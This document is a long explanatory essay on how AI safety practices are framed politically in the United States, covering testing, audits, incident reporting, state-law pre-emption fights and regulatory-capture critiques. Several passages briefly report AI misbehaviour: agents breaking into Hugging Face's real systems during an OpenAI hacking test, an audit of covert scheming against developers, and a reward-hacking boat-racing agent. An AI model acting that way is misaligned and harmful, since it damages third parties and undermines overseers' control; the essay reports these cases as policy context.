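# AI safety as a political cause or as a business and engineering concern, and what the framing does to adoption

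## What safety practices are and what framing means

AI safety practices are what an organisation does to make harm from an artificial intelligence system less likely or less severe. A company can test a model before selling access to it, monitor it in use, report accidents, or let outsiders check its work. According to the *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025), the current discussion of AI safety began around the mid-2010s and grew with generative AI, which produces text, code or images on request.

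People who want these practices disagree about how to present them. Some see them as a public cause that needs elections and laws. Others see them as ordinary risk management that any competent company does without a campaign. Opponents often call AI safety an ideology, or a way for leading companies to protect their position. The disagreement matters only if presentation affects what the public supports, what legislatures pass or what companies do, which is an empirical question.

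### What developers and deployers do

A developer trains AI models. Frontier developers, such as OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude) and Google DeepMind, train the most capable ones. A deployer is a company, such as a bank or an airline, that uses models, usually built by someone else, in its own products or operations.

The main practices of frontier developers appear in much the same form in rival legislative proposals. Anthropic has shared a draft federal bill with members of Congress. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), it would require the largest developers to test models for serious risks, publish safety plans, report major incidents to the Department of Commerce and undergo regular review by outside evaluators. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office shows that a bipartisan draft by two members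 of Congress defines similar concepts, including "frontier AI framework" and "critical safety incident".

A dangerous-capability test measures whether a model could do serious harm if someone directed it to, for instance by breaking into computer networks or helping to make a biological weapon. In July 2026, OpenAI was running one of these tests, which prompted its models to attempt "advanced exploitation" (hacking). During the test, AI agents (models that act on their own through software tools) broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) recounts. In red-teaming, a related exercise, specialists try to get past a model's safeguards with misleading instructions, role-play and repeated questions. Both methods have limits. Anthropic warned in November 2026 that tests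 built on single prompts may miss how a model behaves as a conversation develops, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*.

A frontier safety framework is a published document in which a developer states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework pairs automated tests with deeper assessments by experts.

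Companies use incident reports to tell outsiders that something went wrong, as OpenAI did when it disclosed the Hugging Face breach. Several legislators want a fixed procedure for these reports. One bill would give companies 15 days to report to the Department of Homeland Security. *Chairman Babin Applauds Committee Passage of Bipartisan AI Legislation*, from the House Science Committee Republicans, describes a milder bill that would create a voluntary "AI flaw reporting" programme at NIST, the federal standards agency.

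In an outside audit, people who do not work for the developer examine its models or procedures. OpenAI announced in November 2026 that four research organisations would do this inside the company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists their tasks. Apollo Research studies whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether existing safeguards would detect this. METR assesses alignment (whether a model does what its makers intend) and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and reward. Transluce searches OpenAI's own alignment tests for gaps, and Goodfire analyses models during training. California and dozens of countries want to make audits compulsory, according to CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

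Deployers rarely see inside the models they use, and their practices look more like everyday management. A bank that buys a model to sort loan applications, for example, would begin its risk assessment before signing the contract. Baker Botts, a law firm, advises companies that buy advanced AI to ask their vendors about safety testing, incident reporting and security. For human review, a loan officer would read each refusal the model recommends before the letter goes out. For monitoring, the bank would compare refusal rates month by month and look into any sudden change. Its staff rules might forbid employees to paste customers' files into a public chatbot. The bank can do all of this without an opinion on whether advanced AI could threaten humanity.

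### Frames and party cues

Framing means stressing some considerations about an issue over others, so that the audience gives them more weight. "Outside testing would catch a model that can help a terrorist" and "outside testing would stop companies from hiding defects" are two frames for one proposal. A party cue is information about which party or politician backs a position, and people use it as a shortcut for deciding what to think. "Democrats in Congress support outside testing" is a cue rather than a frame because it gives no reason for testing.

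Frames and party cues often appear together. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion piece in the conservative Washington Examiner, frames independent checks on AI as a measurement problem. It argues that people rely on what developers choose to tell them, so nobody can say how fast the technology is moving. The piece also gives a party cue by calling the bill it favours bipartisan and printing the sponsors' party letters after their names. If it changed a reader's mind, we couldn't tell whether the frame or the cue was responsible.

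Party cues save people effort but sometimes mislead them. *Heuristics Behaving Badly* (Dancey and Sheagley, 2013) used a 2006 survey to examine what citizens knew of their senators' positions on seven prominent votes. Politically interested people were the most likely to be right when a senator voted with her party, and the most likely to be wrong when she voted against it. Researchers still disagree about how much cues change opinion. *Information and Issue Constraints on Party Cues* (Chong and Mullinix, 2019) describes some studies in which people follow their party whatever the policy and others in which they put the policy's details first. *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information* (Tappin and Mckay, 2026) found that information about a policy weakens the influence of cues, but effortful thinking alone does not.

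Polarisation is growing distance between the parties on an issue. It can occur among politicians while voters stay close together, or the other way round, so evidence about Congress is not evidence about the public. For example, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) records that House members launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in November 2026 with two Democrats and a Republican as co-chairs. The launch is evidence that some politicians were cooperating, but not that voters agreed across party lines.

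Salience is how much an issue matters to people when they vote or act, as distinct from their opinion on it. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites one exit poll from the November 2026 congressional elections in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their choice. That figure is high but hard to interpret, because it covers both the behaviour of AI models and data centres' heavy use of power and water. A voter who wanted faster AI development could also have given the same answer as one who wanted a halt.

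### Four labels for overlapping work

"AI ethics" usually refers to harm that AI systems do to people and groups now: discrimination, loss of privacy, and decisions nobody is accountable for. Frontier developers and the research groups around them tend to use "AI safety" for the risk that highly capable systems will escape control, pursue aims their makers did not intend, or help someone cause a catastrophe. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) separates the two communities by time, with ethics concerned with immediate impacts and safety with existential threats. Companies usually call their combined work on fairness, transparency, privacy and safety "responsible AI", and some scholars use the term to cover both ethics and safety.

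The term "AI security" comes from cybersecurity, and governments have adopted it. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) proposes that safety work prevents unintended harm while security work defends against malicious actors, but it acknowledges that many people use the terms interchangeably and that misuse is hard to classify. For example, someone who talks a chatbot into explaining how to make a poison is a malicious actor, but he got the harmful answer without breaking into anything.

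Definitions of AI safety also vary by source. Cisco, which sells network equipment, defines it as keeping a system's behaviour in line with human values and ethics, so ethics is part of safety. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a study of where research on race sits in the AI field, separates the two. It adopts the definition that dominates frontier developers' own safety frameworks, which counts social bias in language models as ethics unless a paper treats it mainly as a frontier-safety problem. The paper acknowledges that its finding about race research therefore follows partly from the definition. But the definition also has a practical consequence, because a developer that works to it could keep every promise in its safety framework without ever testing for discrimination.

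The two research communities rarely engage with each other in their publications. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) collected 3,555 papers, about half from each side, and used a language model to score every available text on how far it engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two. It classed 95.4% as disengaged. Only 32 papers attacked the other side outright, and 59 tried to build something in common. The study defines disengagement as a deliberate refusal to engage, but it gives the lowest score to any paper that never mentions the other field, including one that had no reason to, so the 95.4% figure is better evidence of silence than of hostility.

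A label that determines which harms count can also be a cue to who is speaking. The Republican-led Senate Commerce Committee recommended guardrails to stop federal AI programmes from curtailing speech, and the programmes it named included the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the AI Safety Institute. The word "security" seems more acceptable to both parties. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 concerned "advanced AI security", and a Democrat and a Republican named a bill that would go well beyond the order the American AI Security Act.

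### One practice described four ways

Suppose a developer gives an outside team access to a finished model for thirty days before release. The team tests whether the model can help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, and reports what it finds. Advocates and critics describe this kind of arrangement in at least four ways.

One framing presents safety practices as protection against powerful companies. On this view, a company with a lot of money at stake in a launch should not evaluate its own work, and the main concern is who controls the evaluators. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that, in many cases, OpenAI approves the members of each team from the four organisations working there and chooses which employees they may speak to. People who hold this view tend to care about terms of access and payment. More than a hundred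 signatories to the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) asked that evaluators keep full editorial control, have no other significant business with the developer, and accept no reward that depends on their findings.

Another framing is national security, in which the danger is a hostile state or a terrorist with a capable model, and the natural examiner is the government. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act in November 2026. It would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to covered models before release. The agency would have 30 days, with a possible 30 more. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports Gottheimer's reasoning that private testing organisations lack the necessary capacity and security clearances. Trump's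 June order, by contrast, provides for voluntary access of up to 30 days and expressly rules out compulsory licensing.

The same thirty days can also be described as quality control, like a crash test for a car. Fathom, an organisation that promotes private verification of AI systems under government standards, says this approach would make the systems "more accountable, trusted, and therefore widely used". Companies like this description too. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators to make their products safer, but adds that there are questions about both the science and the evaluators' independence. This framing doesn't require anyone to be at fault, and it presents the customer as the one who benefits.

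Finally, some critics see it as ideological interference. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, examined a draft bill under which federally licensed private auditors would review large developers. It worries that nominally voluntary standards, required disclosures, high compliance costs and auditors with an incentive to be aggressive would together push developers to narrow "the range of lawful speech deemed safe", though it does not accuse the auditors of a political plan. Cato proposes making the rules content-neutral and limiting them to a short list of catastrophic harms. The imaginary test above comes close to that, since it covers only cyberattacks and biological weapons. The objection is much stronger against tests of what a model says about abortion or immigration.

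The outside team would run the same tests under all four descriptions. In actual proposals, though, each description tends to come with its own examiner and its own audience for the results, such as a spy agency that advises the government or a non-profit that publishes its findings. Someone who likes Gottheimer's bill and dislikes Fathom's scheme may be reacting to those differences rather than to the wording. A fair test of framing therefore has to keep the design fixed and vary only the reasons given for it.

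### Three things that "adoption" can mean

Claims that a frame helps or hurts the adoption of safety practices treat three different outcomes as one. Public support is what people say they favour when asked. Enacted law is a rule in force, not a bill, a hearing or a campaign promise. Company behaviour is what developers and deployers actually do.

Public support can fail to become law even when it is broad and the issue matters to voters. The November elections gave Democrats majorities in both chambers from January 2027, but a Republican president stays in office, and Lau and colleagues report that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a select panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions. The AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown of the most powerful systems, has had a sponsor from each party since July but was still in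 committee in late November. Other bills have stalled over pre-emption, which is whether a federal rule should override state laws on the same subject. A voter can strongly support safety testing and have no view on pre-emption, even though it may decide whether the bill passes. Support becomes law more easily when voters decide directly, and on the day of the November elections they passed more than 40 ballot measures restricting data centres.

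A law can also fail to cover the conduct that prompted it. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, but on its face, the bill might not have applied to that breach. As Broadband Breakfast points out, the bill covers systems that a company offers to others and incidents that occur outside structured testing, whereas the breach involved a model that OpenAI had not released and began inside a test.

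Companies sometimes act before any law requires them to. OpenAI tied its agreements with the four assessors to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary commitment, which is a public promise with no legal penalty for breaking it. The company was also under outside pressure, as California sued it over safety the same week. Promises can also differ from practice. In September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had spoken of "employee-like access" for evaluators. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the November terms gave Apollo a list of pre-approved staff to talk to, and one outside researcher said that no assessor could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors may ask to speak to others, and that it expects to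 deepen the arrangement over time.

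## How AI risk became attached to party politics in the United States

AI did not start out as a party issue in the United States. Both chambers of Congress had AI caucuses by 2019, and over the next three years some state AI bills won strong support from both parties. By July 2024, the Republican platform promised to repeal the Democratic president's main AI policy. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) examines how such a change begins by studying state legislatures between 2019 and 2022, when politicians had to vote on specific rules before either party had a settled position on AI.

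The researchers emailed 7,355 state legislators in December 2021 and got answers from 129 offices in 44 states, a response rate of about 2%. They also followed four debates over AI laws in Idaho, Illinois and Colorado through hearings, testimony and votes. They argue that four things can trigger a party fight over a new issue: how people define the problem, which policy tool they propose, who takes part in the debate, and which existing policy area the issue joins.

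Democrats and Republicans mostly agreed on the survey's general questions. About 65% of respondents wanted to start regulating AI now rather than wait, with no significant difference between parties, and 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans called AI's social and ethical risks a major concern. They disagreed more about how government should act. Among Democrats, 67% favored formal regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans. Most of the other Republicans preferred that government monitor companies and offer incentives.

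The answers also depended on what the AI was for. Democrats and Republicans had almost the same views of self-driving cars, but 51% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans thought the risks of police use outweighed the benefits. The police question mentioned civil rights groups' claim that such systems increase arrests in minority neighbourhoods, so the wording may explain part of that gap. The sample included only about 43 Democrats, so the smaller party differences are unreliable.

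### Four triggers in four state debates

A 2019 Idaho bill shows how much the definition of a problem can matter. The bill concerned software that scores defendants awaiting trial to help judges decide whom to release. Supporters first argued that the software could be racially biased. One opponent denied that such bias existed, and a representative of the state's defence lawyers said that the existing bail system was the real source of unfairness. The Republican sponsor, Greg Chaney, then argued instead that, whatever anyone thought about bias, nobody could see how the software weighed its inputs. Legislators removed a requirement to show that the tools were free of bias, kept the requirement to open them to public inspection, and passed the bill unanimously.

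But Chaney made the new argument for a weaker bill, so the vote doesn't show that arguing for transparency would have got the original one passed. The American Bail Coalition, a trade group for bail insurers, also helped draft the bill, and its members stood to lose money if software led judges to release more people without bail.

In 2019, Illinois passed a law with support from both parties that required employers to notify applicants and get their consent before using AI to assess video interviews. Two years later, an amendment required employers who relied solely on AI to choose candidates for in-person interviews to report the race and ethnicity of applicants and hires to the state. A small group of Republicans voted against the amendment, although it had no enforcement provisions and one Republican described it as "dipping our toe in the water". They may have objected to the new reporting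 requirement or to the subject of race, which the amendment had made central to the debate.

The Illinois case also suggests that early agreement can be shallow. Representative Flowers, a Democrat, warned that notification alone might give employers cover to use the software without addressing discrimination. Jacobson and colleagues call such shallow agreement a pseudo-consensus. Democrats may accept a weak rule as a first step, while Republicans accept it because it requires little and makes a stronger rule seem less necessary.

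In 2021, Colorado legislators debated an insurance pricing bill that required insurers to test their own systems for discrimination. Ten insurance associations, two chambers of commerce and two insurance agents opposed the bill or asked for radical changes. Twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it, and no academics testified. Legislators heard each party's usual supporters argue about racial discrimination by business, an issue that already divided the parties, and the bill passed on a party-line vote.

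The following year, Colorado restricted facial recognition, and Republicans split instead of uniting in opposition. The bill paused new purchases by police and public schools, so it concerned education as well as criminal justice. Jacobson and colleagues think this combination kept the debate from becoming the usual argument about policing. But the witnesses were also different. Six academics supported the bill, only two people testified against it, and a representative of the state's police chiefs favoured a pause. With so many differences, nobody can say how much the policy area contributed to the Republican split.

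"Policy subsystem" is political scientists' term for an established policy area with its own officials, interest groups and usual arguments. "Subsystem shopping" means choosing which subsystem a new issue should join, or trying to build a new one around it. It differs from venue shopping, in which campaigners choose an institution, such as a court instead of a legislature. In one example of subsystem shopping, a witness from the American Civil Liberties Union in Idaho described a lawsuit over the state's use of an algorithm in Medicaid decisions. Her organisation did not have to win an argument about crime if legislators came to see the bill as a check on government use of technology, and some who had opposed it became interested.

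The study has serious limits. Few legislators answered the survey, and none from California or Texas did. The case studies cover only bills that became law, so they leave out any that failed because of partisan conflict, where the triggers may have been strongest. The evidence ends in 2022, and none of the four laws dealt with catastrophic risks from frontier models. The four triggers are useful things to look for in federal politics, but the study does not establish how much any of them matters.

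### Local officials moved towards regulation in 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, which gave the public a far more vivid idea of AI. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 524 elected county, municipal and township officials in spring 2022 and 504 a year later. Between the two surveys, agreement that government should regulate AI rose from 43% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 84% among Democrats, halving the gap between the parties from 32 points to 16.

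This is only weak evidence that the partisan gap on AI was narrowing in the months before Biden's order. The rise in overall support was statistically significant, but the difference between the two parties' rates of change was not. The researchers also surveyed a different sample each year, so they could not track whether individual officials changed their minds.

The officials' support for specific measures, such as auditing hiring software or requiring deployed systems to be safe, robust and fair, did not change significantly between the two years. Democrats favoured both measures more than Republicans did, but the parties gave similar answers to most questions about AI's likely effects. Republican officials had become more supportive of regulation in general, but their support for particular regulations had not detectably increased. The state survey showed the same pattern, so the parties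 could still easily come into conflict once a president proposed a specific policy.

### Biden's order and the Republican response

President Biden's executive order on AI, signed on 30 October 2023, defined the problem broadly. The opening of the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) lists fraud, discrimination, bias, disinformation, lost jobs, weaker competition and threats to national security. The accompanying fact sheet, the White House's *President Biden Issues Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), covers safety standards alongside equity, civil rights and support for workers.

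Vice President Kamala Harris made the same connection two days later at a London summit meant to be about catastrophic risk. She asked whether a faulty algorithm that removes an elderly man from his healthcare plan is not "existential for him". According to Fortune (2024), Alondra Nelson, a former White House science official, thought the speech widened the conversation about AI's harms. It brought what researchers call AI ethics and AI safety together in one policy and tied testing for catastrophic risk to equity, the subject that had divided legislators in Colorado and Illinois.

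The order's most contentious tool was compulsory reporting. Under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, developers of powerful models with possible military uses had to share safety test results with the government (Defense One, 2024). Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist and Meta board member, criticised the use of a computing threshold to decide which models needed government scrutiny. He thought regulation would hold the United States back while China advanced. Most of the order, though, concerned the government's own use of AI and standards that could help companies sell it.

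On 15 July 2024, Republican delegates adopted a new platform that promised to repeal Biden's "dangerous" order, which it said "hinders AI Innovation, and imposes Radical Leftwing ideas on the development of this technology". The party was objecting both to the policy tool, as a burden on companies, and to the order's definition of the problem, as left-wing. In place of the order, the platform backed AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing".

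Each side also had allies in the industry. Harris had brought the heads of Google, Microsoft and other companies to the White House, and 15 leading companies had made voluntary safety commitments. Elon Musk, Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz endorsed Trump. Horowitz read the platform's promise aloud on a podcast and said it sounded like a good plan. Trump's running mate, JD Vance, a former venture capitalist, argued at a Senate hearing that premature regulation would "entrench the tech incumbents". This let him oppose AI rules while attacking large technology companies, which became harder once his party was in office.

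Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, blames Biden for the party split. In R Street's *Trump pledges to ax Biden's AI executive order*, he says the order "quickly politicized this issue" and that Biden should have worked with Congress first. He has a point, because an executive order carries one president's name, so it is a party cue from the day he signs it, while a bill can have sponsors from both parties. But Colorado's party-line vote came two years before the order, so the order can't have started the split.

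The two presidents' policies were also more alike than the platform implied. In a 2019 order, Trump told federal agencies to protect civil liberties and privacy when they applied AI. Late in his first term he signed another order on "trustworthy" AI in government, and Fortune reports that those policies carried over into Biden's administration. A lobbyist for software companies saw "a lot of similarity" between the two. Some Republican opposition to Biden's order was about real differences, above all the reporting duty, but the rest may have had more to do with Biden having signed it.

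### From "safety" to "opportunity"

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. Three weeks later, Vance told an international summit in Paris that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" rather than "AI safety", and that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety" (The Spectator, *JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*). Adamson and Madhani (2025) describe his warning about excessive regulation as a rebuke to European efforts to curb AI's risks.

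Vance was trying to move AI into a different policy area. *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (Mintz, 2025) summarises his four priorities as making American AI the global standard, keeping regulation light, keeping models free of ideological bias, and ensuring that growth benefits workers. When AI is discussed in these terms, the natural comparison is with foreign competitors, and a safety rule looks like a handicap. A prominent Republican had also told his supporters that "AI safety" was the other side's phrase. None of the four priorities required Vance to oppose a particular safety practice, such as testing a model before release.

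In July 2025, Trump signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which required agencies to buy only language models that met principles of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Trump and Democrats in Colorado both treated bias as a defect that government should address, but the Democrats had wanted insurers to test their systems for discrimination against protected groups, while Trump wanted developers who sold to the government to remove left-wing bias.

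The order suggests that Republicans don't object to all government standards for AI. A purchasing rule is milder than a general regulation, because developers can avoid it by not selling to the government, but it still puts official pressure on developers over their models' output. Cato's worry that auditors could lead developers to narrow the range of lawful speech seems to apply to federal buyers too.

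### The fight over state AI laws

In 2025, Republican leaders in Congress tried to ban states from regulating AI for ten years. They put the ban in Trump's tax and spending bill, which the Senate could pass under budget rules without Democratic votes. The ban got little attention until after the House passed the bill. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican from Georgia, then said she had not known about the ban when she voted for the bill and would have voted no if she had.

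The Senate's narrower version would have kept states that regulated AI from using a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure, according to Insurance Journal (2025). Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) reports that the ban was the top priority of companies including Microsoft and Meta, and that Trump's technology advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios supported it.

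Republican opponents said that Washington shouldn't override the states, or that children needed protection, but rarely argued that AI needed strict regulation. Sarah Huckabee Sanders, the governor of Arkansas and Trump's former press secretary, organised a letter that 16 other Republican governors signed. It endorsed "American AI dominance" but refused to give up states' powers to protect their citizens. In *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, told Woolf that she wanted Texas to keep regulation light, but that the ban would undo a law the state had just passed to protect children. Some senators also thought that the provision put popular internet grants at risk (Axios, 2025).

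These arguments tied state AI laws to issues on which Republicans already had reasons to support them. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, combined several when she told MeriTalk that the provision could let large technology companies "exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". She had earlier reached a compromise with Ted Cruz, the ban's main supporter in the Senate, to shorten it to five years and exempt some state laws. The deal collapsed after Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and others complained to her office. Blackburn and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, then proposed removing the ban, and on 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to do so. Only Thom Tillis, a Republican from North Carolina, voted to keep it.

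The 99–1 result overstates the Senate's unity. Cruz voted to remove the ban because by then it was going to lose. The number of Republicans who had broken with their leaders earlier is more informative. Woolf names Josh Hawley, Rand Paul and Ron Johnson as rebels, and the legal blog Inside Privacy lists Susan Collins among the amendment's sponsors. With Blackburn, that makes five. Republicans held 53 seats and Vance could break a tie, so they could lose only three votes. The ban failed because a few Republicans joined a united Democratic opposition, but their revolt was still substantial because the ban was a priority of the White House's advisers.

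The vote also did not settle the argument over pre-emption. Blackburn objected to blocking state laws "until Congress passes federally preemptive legislation", such as a bill on children's online safety. Cantwell, in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, also looked forward to a national framework. Both had rejected a ban that offered no federal protection in exchange, so their votes are little guide to how they would treat a bill that combined pre-emption with compulsory safety testing.

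In November 2025, *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* (Weigel, 2025) found Republicans openly split over a new attempt at the ban, with Greene again defending states' rights. In December, Trump turned to an executive order, although some Republicans had attacked Biden for acting without Congress. The order told the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. This was a weaker tool than the ban the Senate had rejected, because an executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself. The order also asked Trump's advisers to draft a federal bill that would override state AI laws except those on child safety, which conceded one of the objections that had defeated the ban.

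Trump's policy became harder to classify in 2026. His June order on AI security included voluntary early access, which is close to the testing that AI safety advocates want, and the White House accord with leading developers also relies on promises. Trump had accepted some safety practices but still refused to require them. Republican voters looking for a party cue would find this much less clear than Vance's speech in Paris.

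Politicians who treat AI as a national security issue can still disagree with the White House, as they have over chip exports. In December 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips, which companies use to train and run AI models, to approved Chinese customers. Lau and colleagues report that by November 2026 the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, and the Democratic House leader, Hakeem Jeffries, both supported adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill.

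### The divisions inside each party

Woolf describes two Republican camps. One consists of technology investors and executives, such as Musk, Andreessen and Peter Thiel, with allies in Congress such as Cruz. The other consists of nationalist populists such as Bannon, Greene and the broadcaster Tucker Carlson. The camps had already quarrelled over visas for skilled foreign workers, which technology companies want and many of Trump's supporters oppose, so AI became part of an existing dispute over how much influence Silicon Valley should have in the party.

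Some religious conservatives have their own reasons to worry about AI. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, a non-profit that urges caution, traces much of the concern on the right to a belief that God gave humans a special place that nothing should supersede. Joe Allen, who works on Bannon's podcast, calls the attempt to build something greater than the human mind blasphemous. But a group of Christian ministers wrote to the White House in May 2025 asking for AI to accelerate "responsibly".

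Several of Woolf's interviewees work for organisations that campaign for AI safeguards, so they have an interest in making the Republican revolt look large. The governors' letter and the Senate vote are better evidence that it was real, but they don't show that the rebels would agree on a law. Paxton wants light regulation with protection for children, while Allen objects to the whole enterprise, and either could vote against a bill that Democrats write.

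Democrats have been more united in public. Every Democratic senator opposed the state-law ban, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat from Connecticut, said afterwards that the AI industry "controls this White House". But the industry has Democratic allies too. In August 2025, Meta, Andreessen's firm and others pledged $200 million to two new super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums if they don't coordinate with candidates. Weigel reports that one of them, Leading the Future, chose as its first target Alex Bores, the Democratic New York assemblyman behind a state AI safety law, who was running in a Democratic primary for Congress. The committee's spokesman, Josh Vlasto, had once advised Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate.

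The attack may have helped Bores, who had been far from the frontrunner. Vlasto accused him of serving the effective altruism movement, whose members have long worried about AI catastrophe, and Bores replied that his opponents were looking for a "boogeyman". A few days later, the committee's non-profit arm began running advertisements that asked lawmakers to set some AI standards to protect children and jobs while letting American companies win, so the industry's allies no longer publicly opposed all rules.

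Since the 2026 midterms, Democrats have also disagreed about how Congress should organise its work on AI. Chris Van Hollen, who challenged Schumer for the Senate leadership, had backed a joint committee on AI. Schumer won on 1 December and has not said whether he supports one. Nothing suggests that senators chose between the two men because of AI.

The FRONTIER Act, a House bill that Democrat Lori Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte wrote together, may be a better test of whether the parties can still cooperate. According to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues cite, Trahan was revising the bill in November 2026 so that it would override only state laws weaker than its own rules. The new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when developers use AI to build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not yet agreed to the changes,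 and Trahan was considering going ahead without him. Something similar had happened on a smaller scale in Illinois, where a rule that both parties supported began to lose Republican votes as it became more demanding.

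## The view that AI safety is an ideological or self-interested cause

Some people reject the campaign for AI safety because of who runs it or what they think it is for. Investors and officials on the technology right say that safety rules would shield the largest developers from competition, restrict speech and let China catch up, to prevent harms that nobody has shown to be likely. Critics on the left and in AI ethics say that talk of catastrophe advertises AI products and draws attention away from people whom AI already harms. The two groups mostly want opposite things from government, but both tell the public to distrust warnings from AI companies.

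### Andreessen's manifesto

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made the broadest version of the ideological charge in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), two weeks before Biden signed his executive order. He wrote that AI could prevent many common causes of death, from car crashes to pandemics, so people who slow it down are responsible for deaths it would have prevented. 404 Media's *Marc Andreesen Manifesto Says AI Regulation Is a Form of Murder* quotes his conclusion that impeding AI "is a form of murder". The argument works only if AI would prevent more deaths than it causes, because a delay that prevents a disaster also saves lives.

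Andreessen also blamed a "mass demoralization campaign" that he said had lasted six decades. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) reprints the names he thought it operated under, including "existential risk", "tech ethics", "trust and safety" and "risk management". People who want to present AI safety as an ordinary business matter often choose "risk management" because it sounds neutral, but it didn't sound neutral to Andreessen.

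### Clark's essay and Sacks's charge

David Sacks, another venture capitalist, makes a narrower case. He was the White House AI czar until March 2026 and now chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. Freedom Bunker's partisan article *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes a May 2025 podcast in which he called loss of control and mass unemployment "legitimate things to worry about". He complained that Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exaggerated them far beyond the evidence.

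That October, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy gave him a better target. In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, Clark (2025) compared humanity to a child who sees frightening shapes in a dark bedroom. The child turns on the light and finds a pile of clothes, but with AI, Clark said, the light reveals "a real and mysterious creature". He was afraid partly because Anthropic's newest model had shown more signs of situational awareness, sometimes acting as though it knew it was a tool, and because AI systems had started to write parts of the software used to build their successors. He also recalled a 2016 experiment in which a system learning to play a boat-racing game never finished the race, because it could score more by circling and repeatedly setting itself on fire.

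Clark's policy request was milder. He wanted the public to make developers publish what they know about AI's effects on jobs, mental health and child safety, and about models that pursue the wrong aims. But he also said that a public crisis gives policymakers "air cover for more ambitious things", which a suspicious reader could take as a plan to exploit one.

Sacks replied the next day, claiming that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy" and was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem" (Pietsch, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, 2025). The two sides had already clashed over state laws. Anthropic had called a proposed ban on such laws "too blunt" and had later endorsed a California safety bill (Axios, *New AI battle*, 2025).

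Clark called the attack "perplexing". A week later, Amodei published a longer reply, *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025), which did not repeat Clark's description of AI as a creature. Amodei praised Vance, listed Anthropic's government work, including a $200 million defence agreement, and said that managing AI's effects should be "policy over politics". Both men were describing the same company's concerns, but Clark was addressing an AI conference and Amodei was addressing the administration. The reply shows how quickly a company can change its frame under political attack, though Amodei did not withdraw Anthropic's support for the California law.

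### How regulatory capture would work

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the companies it is supposed to control. In Sacks's version, it begins when a leading developer warns of catastrophe and legislators respond with rules. Companies then have to pay people to run tests, write documents and deal with officials, and many of these costs don't shrink with the size of the company. If compliance costs $5 million a year, that is less than 0.1% of revenue for a company that brings in $7 billion, but half the revenue of a startup that brings in $10 million. Some startups give up, and the large developer has fewer competitors. If its staff also become the regulator's main source of expertise, the rules will probably keep favoring it.

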